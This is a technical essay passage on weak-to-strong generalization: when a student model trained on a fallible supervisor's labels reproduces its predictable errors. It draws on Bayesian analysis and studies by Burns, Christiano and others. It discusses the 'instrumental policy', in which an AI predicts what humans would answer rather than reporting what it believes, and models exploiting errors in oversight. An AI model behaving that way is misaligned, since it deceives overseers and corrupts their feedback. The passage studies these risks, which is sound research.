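In the last row, the student ends up worse than its supervisor. The supervisor still gets 40% of the difficult half right, but the student gives the more common label every time and gets none of it right. In the second row, the errors are concentrated on a recognizable group of questions and still do no harm to the student's top answers, because they remain in the minority. (The student's probabilities do change, as they did for the long programs.)

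Random errors disappear only if the developer takes the student's most probable answer. If the developer instead samples answers according to the student's probabilities, as chatbots usually do with text, the careless supervisor's 30% error rate returns.

Taking a majority vote among several supervisors has a similar effect to taking the top answer. If nine annotators each err independently 30% of the time on a type of question, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If each errs 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time, so the vote makes the labels more consistent but less accurate than a single annotator's.

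### Errors that only some students can foresee

The careless supervisor's errors can follow an exact rule and still be unpredictable to the student. Suppose a grader works through a stack of papers and stops reading properly after the fiftieth. If the training file doesn't record each paper's position in the stack, the student can't apply that rule, and as far as it can tell, every paper has the same probability of a careless mark. If someone adds a column with the time of marking, the errors become predictable, and the student with the lowest loss is now one that predicts them, even though the labels are the same.

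Whether a student can predict a supervisor's errors depends on its capacity as well as the information it has. If a program flips a label whenever a cryptographic checksum of the text is divisible by three, its errors are deterministic, and the input contains everything needed to predict them. But for a student that can't compute the checksum, the errors would be effectively random and affect a third of the labels, so it would do best to predict the true answer with about 67% confidence.

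The error rates in the formulas are therefore averages over inputs that the student treats alike. A better student can tell more inputs apart, which helps it find both the truth and the supervisor's mistakes. It may discover that an apparently uniform 30% error rate is really 100% on some inputs and zero on the rest. If the supervisor is a small language model that always gives the same answer to the same input, a student able to reproduce that model's computation could predict all of its errors.

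### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their work on weak-to-strong generalization. They used SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and made the task judging whether a proposed answer is correct. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each example into a long list of numerical features. The supervisors and students were linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of such features. A supervisor saw only the first $k$ features, and its student saw at least as many, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring any extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples with correct labels, then had them label another 13,000 for the students.

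They compared three kinds of error:

- *Fully simulatable.* The students trained on the supervisors' own labels did not improve much on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels on test questions substantially more often than those labels were correct. A student that was always right would agree with a supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so the additional agreement has to come from shared mistakes.
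- *Unsimulatable.* The researchers took the correct labels and flipped random ones until the accuracy matched that of the supervisors. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.
- *Mixed.* They took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features and added random flips. Students with access to all the features recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor before the flips.

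The mixed case is the most informative because its labels contained both kinds of error. The students removed most of the damage from the random flips and reached roughly the supervisor's own accuracy, as the theory of lowest loss predicts. Even in the fully simulatable case, agreement fell short of 100%. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the finite training set and a light penalty on large weights.

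Their next experiment used full language models and several datasets. For each dataset they started from the correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak supervisor's error rate. They chose the labels to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- on the examples where a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident;
- on the examples that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

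The results were compared with those from training on the weak supervisor's real labels. All six sets of labels were equally accurate, but the students' performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly depending on where the errors fell. When every one of the longest prompts is mislabeled, a student can predict the errors from prompt length alone. Flipping the labels that the strong model was most confident about puts the errors where a capable student has the most reason to disagree with the labels.

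The errors also differed in how quickly students learned them. With a weak model's real errors, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students overfit to them much sooner. With random errors, generalization often improved throughout training, and students learned the correct pattern in the labels without learning the errors.

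In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's label. The supervisor and its errors stayed the same, but average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. An auxiliary loss term that encourages the student to make confident predictions had given a PGR of around 0.8 on the original tasks. With the label in the prompt, it gave an average of 0.046, with wide variation between tasks. This test is extreme, because real inputs rarely include the supervisor's label, but it isolates the effect of making errors easy to predict.

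Random errors are much less harmful than predictable ones, but adding random errors deliberately doesn't hide the predictable ones. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to a weak model's labels, students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but their final performance didn't improve. Random flips make the most common label for each input less dominant without changing which label is most common, so on inputs where the supervisor is usually wrong, the wrong label remains the most common.

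### The dispute over massive label noise

Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the more optimistic of the two characters finds the argument plausible as philosophy but doesn't see how to reconcile it with experiments on label noise. Networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. Extrapolating from that, she would expect biased ratings to cause a small loss of performance, not a catastrophe.

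In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added a fixed number of randomly labeled images to a training set for every correctly labeled one, then tested the networks on clean data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. Larger networks tended to tolerate the noise better. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% on MNIST at the highest noise level.

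These numbers are less mysterious than they look. There are ten digits, so a random label is correct a tenth of the time. Out of 101 labels, one is correct by design and about ten more by chance, for a total of 11, while each wrong digit gets about ten. The right digit is still the most common label for every kind of image. (Twenty *wrong* labels for every correct one would be a different matter. There are only nine wrong digits to share them, so at least one would be more common than the right digit.)

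Detecting this small lead takes a lot of data. With ten random labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels, or 22,000 examples in all, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. With fifty random labels per clean one, they needed about 10,000 clean labels, or more than half a million examples in all.

They also ran a test closer to Yudkowsky's claim. With twenty noisy labels per clean one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, in one version favoring the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, and then it dropped. This is again what minimizing loss should produce, because the top answer doesn't change until a wrong label is as common as the right one.

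The study doesn't include a supervisor that is usually wrong about some recognizable kind of image. Rolnick and colleagues say that their noise can depend on the correct class "but not on the image itself", so a badly written 4 is no more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues point out in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that results showing robustness typically rest on this assumption. They argue that the distribution of noise over inputs matters as well as the amount.

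So I think the objection fails against the claim that a student will learn predictable errors, because it relies on the easy case.

It does count against the cruder view that a large number of labeling errors is enough to ruin a student. It also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's wording, since an error can be regular and have a short description without changing the student's top answer. For example, if a supervisor labels 40% of all 1s as 7s, the error is very regular, but the best-fitting student still classifies every 1 correctly.

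The dispute is then about whether there are recognizable kinds of input on which raters are wrong more often than right. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about the same passage of *AGI Ruin*, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that "bias" misleadingly suggests ratings that are roughly right everywhere. This participant thinks such ratings would be fine, but that human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations. The everyday examples, such as a day at a theme park where queueing takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory, make it plausible that such situations exist. They don't establish how common these situations are or how much harm would follow.

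Members of Google DeepMind's alignment team also disagreed more about the consequences of the errors than about the errors themselves. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one member mostly agrees that raters err systematically but calls the point misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit errors in the oversight. Another agrees with the statement as worded but is unsure whether developers can build in enough self-correction where human feedback matters most. A supervisor smarter than its student would make some errors that the student can't foresee. But it could still have simple biases, such as judging answers partly by length, that even a very weak student could predict by counting words.

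### How regular human errors are

Some human errors are close to random. The statistical method in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) assumes that coders make mistakes independently and that a text affects their labels only through its true category. The paper argues that this is reasonable when coding rules are clear enough to settle almost every case, because most of the remaining errors should then be random slips. This is an argument rather than a measurement of coders' errors.

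Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, object to treating labeling errors as random by default. Borrowing from survey research, they split an annotator's error into parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\beta_j}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{\rho_i}_{\text{annotator}} + \underbrace{\sigma_{ijt}}_{\text{occasion}}$$

The item term covers difficulties in the example, such as an ambiguous claim that leads every annotator to the same wrong label. The annotator term covers stable personal tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge. The occasion term covers passing influences like tiredness, which can lead one person to label the same claim differently on two days. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to a dataset in which several annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found evidence for all three terms.

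How well a student can predict labeling errors depends on the information it receives. It can often identify a confusing item from the text. It can learn an annotator's personal bias if that annotator labeled everything, or if the data records who labeled each item. If a hundred people share the work anonymously, the student can't match a given label to an annotator's bias, and opposite biases partly cancel. It can't predict errors caused by tiredness unless something in the input indicates that the annotator was tired.

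Annotators can predictably make more errors on difficult items and still be wrong less than half the time. If an ambiguous sentence splits them 60 to 40 in favor of the right answer, the student becomes less confident, but its top answer is still correct. We therefore can't infer how often the majority of annotators is wrong just from finding that item difficulty contributes to error.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) deliberately created errors of this kind to study them. They degraded clean images with blur, fog, specks and similar effects, then had a varied pool of classifiers label them. For example, specks that fill in the open top of a handwritten 4 make it look like a 9, so the wrong label has a visible cause in the image. On CIFAR-10, some of these settings produced label distributions closer to human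 uncertainty than those of an existing artificial benchmark. They also exposed failures in Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, that did not appear at comparable noise levels when the errors came from unreliable raters.

That study used classifiers in place of people, so it is indirect evidence about human mistakes. It does suggest that a method's success on random noise is a poor guide to how well it will handle errors caused by hard inputs. The tasks that worry AI safety researchers, such as checking a very long program for subtle flaws, are more like labeling the degraded images than coding data with a clear rulebook, because the input contains what makes the supervisor err, and a capable student may be able to detect it.

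## Prior preference against evidence in a Bayesian account

When a supervisor's errors are predictable, a student that imitates the supervisor gets the lowest loss. The number of labels needed to produce such a student depends partly on what it was inclined to do before seeing them. Bayesian statistics measures that inclination and the evidence from the labels on the same scale.

Consider two rival hypotheses about a training set. Under hypothesis $T$, the labels follow the truth, apart from random slips. Under hypothesis $S$, they follow the supervisor, including its errors on recognizable kinds of question. A truth-tracking student acts as if $T$ were true, and a supervisor-predicting student acts as if $S$ were. After the labels $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two:

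$$\underbrace{\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(T)}{P(S)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid S)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

The prior odds express the student's preference between the two hypotheses before it sees any labels. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed labels are under each hypothesis.

The supervisor in the earlier example is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions and wrong 90% of the time on a recognizable fifth of questions. Hypothesis $S$ predicts labels at exactly these rates, while $T$ assigns the true answer a probability of 78% on every question. When the supervisor mislabels a recognizable question, the odds shift toward $S$ by a factor of about 4.1, because $S$ gave that label a probability of 90% and $T$ only 22%. A correct label on an ordinary question shifts the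 odds toward $S$ by a factor of only 1.2. Other labels shift the odds toward $T$, by a factor of 4.4 for a wrong label on an ordinary question and 7.8 for a correct label on a recognizable one.

On average, each label moves the logarithm of the odds toward $S$ by 0.303 nats, which is the difference in expected loss between the two students. A prior advantage is easier to picture in bits, where each bit doubles the odds and is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. If $T$ starts $k$ bits ahead, its advantage runs out after about

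$$n = \frac{0.693\,k}{0.303} \approx 2.3\,k \text{ labels}$$

An advantage of 1,000 bits means prior odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1, but about 2,290 labels cancel it, give or take about 110 due to chance. The next 100 labels move the odds from even to more than a trillion to one for $S$. The odds shift this quickly because the evidence keeps growing with the number of labels, while the prior counts only once.

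How long the advantage lasts depends on how different the two hypotheses' predictions are:

| What the student compares with the supervisor's label distribution | Gap per label (nats) | Labels needed to use up 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| True answer always at 78% | 0.303 | 2,290 |
| True answer at 95%, or 51% on recognizable questions | 0.077 | 9,000 |
| True answer at one fixed confidence, with recognizable questions only 0.2% of the data | 0.0047 | 147,000 |
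| True answer at 95%, with no recognizable questions in the data | 0 | no number is enough |

The second row is close to the best result a truth-tracking hypothesis can get on the original labels. Any hypothesis that ranks every true answer first loses at least 0.074 nats per label, so a 1,000-bit advantage lasts for at most about 9,400 labels. Reducing the supervisor's error rate helps much more.

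### Inductive bias as a prior

A neural network has an inductive bias, which can be expressed as a prior even though the network has no explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities attached. One way is to set a function's prior probability to the probability that a network with random parameters computes it, so functions that many parameter settings produce have a high prior probability.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initial parameters would give a model within 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. The estimate is one in a number with 360 million zeros, or about 1.2 billion bits. A 1,000-bit difference between two students would be less than a millionth of that. The prior odds between two behaviors depend on the difference between two such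 huge numbers, so an estimate for one network is little help in determining which behavior the architecture favors.

In fine-tuning, the student starts from pretrained parameters, so its prior preference includes what it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues relied on this when they suggested that a weak supervisor need only draw out knowledge that a large pretrained model already has. A preference for simple functions also contributes to the prior, and it could favor either student.

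### When the labels contain no mistakes

Suppose a developer removes the recognizable questions from the training set. The supervisor is right 95% of the time on the remaining questions, so $T$ and $S$ both assign the true answer a probability of 95%. Every label then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million labels leave the odds between $T$ and $S$ unchanged. What the student does with a recognizable question after training therefore depends only on the prior.

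Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyzed this situation in 2021. He imagined training an AI system to do some task and to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. He hoped the system would learn the *intended policy*, which translates the system's own picture of the world into language and reports it honestly. It could instead learn an *instrumental policy*, which answers well only because good answers get a low loss, for example by predicting what a person would say. If the system predicts a merger that no person could have known about, the intended policy reports it, while the instrumental policy gives the answer a person would have given.

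Christiano had two reasons to expect training to produce the instrumental policy. First, the training data may contain predictable errors, in which case the instrumental policy gets the lower loss. Second, a system that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas honest answering may require new machinery to translate its internal concepts into human language. In the odds formula, the first reason affects the likelihood ratio and the second affects the prior. Christiano also concluded that if developers keep collecting labels that sometimes contain such errors, and do nothing to correct for them, the system ends up with the instrumental policy however good its inductive bias is. The 2.3-labels-per-bit calculation illustrates this conclusion.

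To illustrate the second reason, he used invented figures, supposing that honest translation takes 10,000 bits to specify and prediction of human answers takes 1,000. The prior would then favor the instrumental policy by 9,000 bits, and labels without mistakes would never reduce that advantage.

A follow-up to this work, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, examines whether prediction really has the higher prior probability. It compares two models that share a picture of the world and a way of reasoning, and differ only in the final step. One translates its conclusions into language, and the other looks up its conclusion about what a person would answer. Both fit the data perfectly, so only their prior probabilities separate them. Honest translation needs a complete map between internal concepts and language, which seems complex to specify. But a model of the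 world that includes people must already contain a good deal of information about language, which honest translation might reuse. The post describes this as very plausible, in which case prediction loses its advantage in the prior. Reuse could fail if the model represents people as collections of neurons, with no readable account of language. It could also backfire if the model represents people's reasoning together with their biases, because the simplest way to reuse the language would copy the mistakes too.

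Many machine-learning researchers expect the opposite. From years of conversations with them, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected sufficiently capable models to generalize by honestly reporting what they believe. To them, answering as well as possible seems a more natural way to produce correct answers than modeling the person who wrote them. In Bayesian terms, they think the prior favors truth-tracking. Such a prior would be enough if the labels had no errors, but if predictable errors kept appearing, it would only delay imitation of the supervisor. The optimists therefore need to be right about the prior and also have a way to keep recognizable errors rare.

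Written answers make a tie harder. One reader pointed out to Christiano that a correct answer can have many wordings, and the model has to pick the one the person would use. Suppose there are eight equally good wordings and the supervisor always chooses the same one. A student that knows the right answer but spreads its probability evenly over all eight loses $\ln 8$ nats, or 3 bits, more per answer than a student that predicts the wording. This would erase a 1,000-bit advantage after 334 answers, even if every answer were correct. The truth-tracking student can avoid this extra loss by learning the supervisor's style and nothing else about the supervisor. Whether training separates style from judgment in this way again depends on inductive bias.

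### A student that contains its supervisor

A November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, which shares the title *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* with the paper by Burns and colleagues, starts from what it calls a naive Bayesian perspective. On this view, if a strong student has more hypotheses than its weak supervisor, one of them must describe the supervisor. With enough labels, that hypothesis becomes the most probable, and the student learns to imitate the supervisor.

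The post shows that this doesn't follow. In its example, a supervisor gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about a coin: that it always lands heads, and that it always lands tails. A developer who samples labels from this supervisor one at a time gets a mixed sequence such as HTTHT, because the labels come from an average of the two hypotheses. The student may have both hypotheses and many others, but none that matches this average by making each flip 50–50. The post compares this to running old video games on modern machines, where faithful emulation takes far more computing power than the original console had.

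Taken literally, the example leaves the posterior undefined, because both hypotheses give any mixed sequence zero probability. Suppose instead that each allows exceptions 1% of the time. Each head then moves the log odds by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ nats toward "heads", and each tail moves them back by the same amount. In 100 fair flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten. A student with only these two hypotheses would therefore be almost certain that the coin nearly always lands heads, or almost certain that it nearly always lands tails, depending on chance.

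One commenter found the example unfair, since a supervisor with those beliefs would produce either all heads or all tails. The author's reply offers a clearer case. A supervisor gives aligned answers (the kind its developers want) 90% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time. A student that has an "aligned" hypothesis and a "misaligned" one, but no 90–10 mixture, settles on "aligned" and outperforms its supervisor. If the hypotheses again allow 1% exceptions, the odds move toward "aligned" by an average of 3.7 nats per label, so the student settles on it almost immediately.

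If the student has the 90–10 mixture, the mixture gains 0.144 nats on "aligned" with each label, so about 4,800 labels outweigh a 1,000-bit preference for "aligned". A language model almost certainly has the mixture for short answers, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token and lowering one from 99% to 90% is a small adjustment. The example applies better to complicated mistakes that the student can't easily reproduce. The reply also concedes that this Bayesian model probably understates the importance of gradient descent.

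The post's other illustration is a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The author is puzzled that readers don't treat the typos as random noise and make typos at the same rate. As with the careless supervisor's labels, a student can learn the error rate, but it reproduces that rate only if the developer samples its answers instead of taking the most probable one.

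### When no hypothesis fits the labels

The reader of the textbook has no hypothesis that fits the text exactly. Bayesian learning still has a definite result in such cases. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give the approximate posterior after many observations. For a hypothesis $h$ that predicts the distribution $p_h$, when the labels actually come from $q$, it is

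$$P(h \mid D) \;\propto\; P(h)\; e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_h)}$$

As $n$ grows, the probability concentrates on whichever hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the labels, even if the fit is poor.

A student that can't represent its supervisor may therefore still learn to imitate part of it. Suppose that, in the 80/20 example, the student can recognize only half of the troublesome questions. Its best available forecast assigns the true answer a probability of 10% on those and about 86% on everything else. This doesn't match the label distribution, but its loss is 0.123 nats per label lower than that of forecasting 78% everywhere, enough to outweigh a 1,000-bit preference for the truth after about 5,600 labels. The student's top answers are then right on 90% of questions, compared with 78% of the supervisor's labels, but it still gives the supervisor's usual wrong answer on the troublesome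 questions it recognizes.

Miller and Dunson describe how large datasets make this kind of problem worse. Suppose experimenters test whether a coin is fair, and slight recording errors make a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time. With few flips, the data fit 50% about as well as 51%, and the posterior favors the correct conclusion that the coin is fair. With enough flips, the posterior probability that the coin is fair falls toward zero. Small datasets offer some protection because they lack the statistical power to reveal small departures from a simple hypothesis.

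### Limiting how much the labels count

The LessWrong post proposes to restore that protection deliberately by using *virtual evidence*. An ordinary Bayesian update on a statement makes it certain, while virtual evidence multiplies the statement's odds by a chosen factor. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from two thirds to four fifths. A developer could choose a large factor where the supervisor is probably right and a small one elsewhere.

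Softer updates don't prevent imitation by themselves. If every label counts for a tenth of its normal weight, the 1,000-bit advantage runs out after 22,900 labels instead of 2,290. The LessWrong post therefore also limits the total influence of the supervisor's labels, by making each additional label count for less so that the sum never exceeds a fixed amount. The post doesn't define that amount, and according to a footnote, the author rushed the formal details to meet a deadline.

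One way to fill in the details is to give label $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ln \frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \ln \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} + \sum_i w_i \ln \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, T)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, S)}$$

Suppose the developer chooses the weights so that the sum can never move the odds by more than 20 nats. A prior advantage of 30 bits, about a billion to one, equals 20.8 nats. Even if all 20 nats count against $T$, it stays ahead by 0.8 nats, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. A student that averages the two hypotheses' predictions according to those odds gives the true answer a probability of 57% on the recognizable questions, so its top answer is still right. With a prior advantage of 28 bits, or 19.4 nats, $T$ could fall behind.

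A limit on the evidence preserves whatever preference the student started with. If Christiano's second reason is correct and the prior favors predicting people, the limit preserves that preference too.

Limiting the total evidence from labels also discounts true labels as well as false ones. Suppose a history course requires dates in an old calendar, and the student starts with a 40-bit (27.7-nat) preference for the modern one. Even if every label correctly uses the old calendar, 20 nats of evidence leave the required rule 7.7 nats behind, with odds of more than 2,000 to 1 against it. Ordinary updating, without the limit, would overcome the preference after a few dozen informative labels.

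The same limit restricts how much a student can learn about a task. In the 80/20 example, 20 nats correspond to about 66 labels at full weight. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the student could gain only about 66 bits from the whole dataset, however large it is. That may be enough to select a skill the student almost has already, but it isn't enough to learn a complicated new one. A developer who knew which questions the supervisor gets wrong would do better to give the labels on those questions no weight and keep the others at full weight.

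Miller and Dunson worked out a limit of this kind a decade earlier for ordinary statistical models. They raise the likelihood to the power $1/(1 + n/\alpha)$, so that $n$ observations count as

$$\frac{n}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

which is always less than $\alpha$. Every observation gets the same weight, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. In the coin example, they wanted to tolerate faults of about two percentage points and set $\alpha$ to 1,250. With data that showed 51% heads, the method kept a high probability on a fair coin however many flips they added. When the data showed 56% heads, it turned against the fair coin once there were enough flips.

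Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of how far the data depart from the intended hypothesis. Miller and Dunson set $1/\alpha$ to the expected size of the corruption, measured as a KL divergence. For the 80/20 supervisor and the 78% forecast, the divergence is 0.303 nats, so $\alpha$ is about 3.3. Any number of labels from this supervisor would then count as roughly three. The method is meant for slight corruption, and a supervisor that is usually wrong on a fifth of all questions is far outside that range. The main disadvantage Miller and Dunson name is that the posterior remains more uncertain than one would like when the data are cleaner than expected.

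The LessWrong post proposes virtual evidence only as a target for training to approximate. It says the target offers no additional hope for superhuman performance or for generalization to new kinds of input.

### How closely gradient descent follows Bayes' rule

These calculations describe an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis at once, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of parameters. The calculations are useful for real students only if the two procedures tend to reach similar results.

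*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The paper estimated how often training to zero error produced a particular function and compared that frequency with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two correlated closely across standard networks and datasets, and the paper concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". Every function in the comparison fitted the training labels perfectly, so the result bears most directly on the case where the labels contain no mistakes and the prior determines which function is learned.

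When the functions differ in loss, theory supports a looser resemblance between training and the Bayesian posterior. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD with small steps and small batches eventually samples from a tempered posterior, a version of the Bayesian one in which a "temperature" controls how strongly low loss is favored. The temperature rises with the step size and falls with the batch size and the number of examples. Without any noise, however, training can get stuck in a local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the Bayesian posterior can't get stuck this way while any noise remains, so the two may end in different places. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, likewise find that SGD's long-run behavior within a region resembles a tempered posterior, once they account for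 which parameter settings training can easily reach. A student might therefore keep tracking the truth long after the odds favor imitating the supervisor, because training can't easily reach imitation from its current parameters.

Scherlis and Belrose consider it "likely false" that training real networks amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. A variant of SGD with deliberately added noise would sample from it in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each separate low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to that region's prior probability, but doesn't follow Bayes' rule within the region.

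Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the odds formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from a fixed collection of tasks. In one setting, each sequence listed balls drawn from one of a limited number of urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. A *memorizing* predictor works out which training urn produced the sequence. A *generalizing* predictor estimates the urn's proportions from the sequence alone, so it also works on new urns. The memorizing predictor has lower loss on the training urns but is more complex. With an intermediate number of urns, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one.

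Wurgaft and colleagues modeled the log odds of memorizing over generalizing as

$$\gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L \;-\; \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K$ is the prior penalty for its greater complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$ describe how quickly the network learns. With three numbers fitted in each setting, the Bayesian model predicted the networks' outputs throughout training with high accuracy, including under conditions not used for fitting. In a linear-regression setting, for example, it explained 97% of the variation on average.

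The exponent matters because the calculation of 2.3 labels per bit assumes that evidence grows in proportion to the number of labels, and in these networks it grew more slowly. If $a$ were one half and $\gamma$ were 1, a 1,000-bit advantage for the truth in the 80/20 example would last about 5.2 million labels instead of 2,290, and doubling the advantage would make it last four times as long. The simple calculation therefore better describes the speed of an ideal learner than that of a neural network. When the two predictors' losses are almost equal, the formula allows the generalizing predictor to persist indefinitely, just as a truth-tracking prior persists when the labels contain no mistakes.

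None of these experiments involved a supervisor that makes recognizable mistakes, and each had only two main strategies to compare. In them, wider networks more readily shifted toward memorizing, and the fitted complexity penalty fell exponentially with width. If the same holds for a supervisor's errors, a larger student would begin reproducing those errors after fewer labels.

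## Why labels alone cannot separate truth from error

The truth-tracking hypothesis lost the Bayesian comparison because it did not account for the supervisor's recognizable mistakes. The natural repair is to have the student model those mistakes, treating the true answer as a hidden variable and the label as a distorted version of it. One part of the student would estimate $g(x)$, the probability that the true answer is "yes", and another would estimate $r_1(x)$ and $r_0(x)$, the probabilities that the supervisor mislabels a true "yes" and a true "no". Training would fit both parts to the labels through the earlier formula, $q = (1 - r_1)\,g + r_0\,(1 - g)$. The developer would then discard the error part and use $g$. Such a student could match the label distribution exactly, mistakes included, while its $g$ gave the true answer to every question.

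The loss depends only on $q$, and many combinations of $g$, $r_1$ and $r_0$ produce the same $q$. Take a recognizable question from the 80/20 example, to which the supervisor answers "yes" 90% of the time. The loss is the same whether the student concludes that the true answer is "yes" and the supervisor is right 90% of the time, or that the true answer is "no" and the supervisor is wrong 90% of the time. The student can also get the same loss by setting both error rates to zero and $g$ to 90%, which turns it back into an ordinary supervisor-predicting student.

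With numerical labels, the ambiguity takes one line of algebra. If the label $y$ is the true answer $y^*$ plus an error $e$, then for any function $h$ of the input,

$$y = y^* + e = (y^* + h) + (e - h)$$

A student that adds $h$ to its estimate of the truth and subtracts $h$ from its estimate of the error fits every label as well as before. If $h$ equals $e$, the student's estimate of the truth is the supervisor's opinion.

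With this repair, the explanation that had fit the labels worse now fits them equally well. Every label has a likelihood ratio of 1 between two such explanations, so the posterior over the truth depends on what the student assumed about the supervisor beforehand. If it assumed that the supervisor is right more often than wrong on every kind of question, it will wrongly conclude that the answer to the recognizable question is "yes". It would get the right answer if it assumed that the supervisor is wrong more often than right on recognizable questions, but someone has to know to make that assumption.

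Labels alone can fail to separate truth from error even when the error rates are the same for every input. Hanada and Futami (2026) give an example in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. As a score rises from 0 to 1, the share of "yes" labels rises steadily from 35% to 65%. A supervisor that mislabels 20% of cases would produce this pattern if the true share of "yes" rose from 25% to 75%, but so would one that mislabels 10% if the true share rose from about 31% to 69%. A developer cannot determine which is correct from this supervisor's labels, no matter how many they collect.

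### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct a case where the missing information reverses a developer's decision. Each input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$. Each feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others. Two supervisors give the labels

$$y_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad y_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The student can use only $u$ and $z$. Since these carry no information about $v$, its best fit to supervisor 1's labels is $2u + z$. In one world the true answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, and in the other it is $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$. The inputs, the labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, but the errors are not:

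| Mean squared error against the truth | Truth is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | Truth is $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | 3 |

In the first world, the $v$ in supervisor 1's labels is correct, and the student loses it. In the second, it has the wrong sign, so losing it removes part of the error. A developer should therefore use supervisor 1's answers directly in the first world and train a student in the second. Li and Cai prove that, even with unlimited labels from both supervisors, any procedure without clean labels gets the sign of the gain from training a student wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. The best mix of the supervisors' labels also changes, from 5/8 supervisor 1 and 3/8 supervisor 2 in the first world to 3/8 supervisor 1 and 5/8 supervisor 2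 in the second.

Comparing the supervisors' labels doesn't separate truth from error, because the truth cancels out of the difference: $y_1 - y_2 = e_1 - e_2$. The error they have in common cancels too, so their disagreements show only how their errors differ.

Even knowing how the supervisors learned isn't always enough to separate truth from error. Suppose the true answer is $u + v + 2z$ in one world and $u + v - 2z$ in another. Supervisor 1 can use only $u$ and supervisor 2 only $v$, and each fits the true answers as well as it can. Their labels are then $u$ and $v$ in both worlds, each with a mean squared error of 5. If a student that can output only multiples of $u - v + 2z$ trains on supervisor 1, its error is 1/6 lower than the supervisor's in the first world and 5/2 higher in the second. This setup is a little like the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, where the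 small supervisor had itself learned from ground truth.

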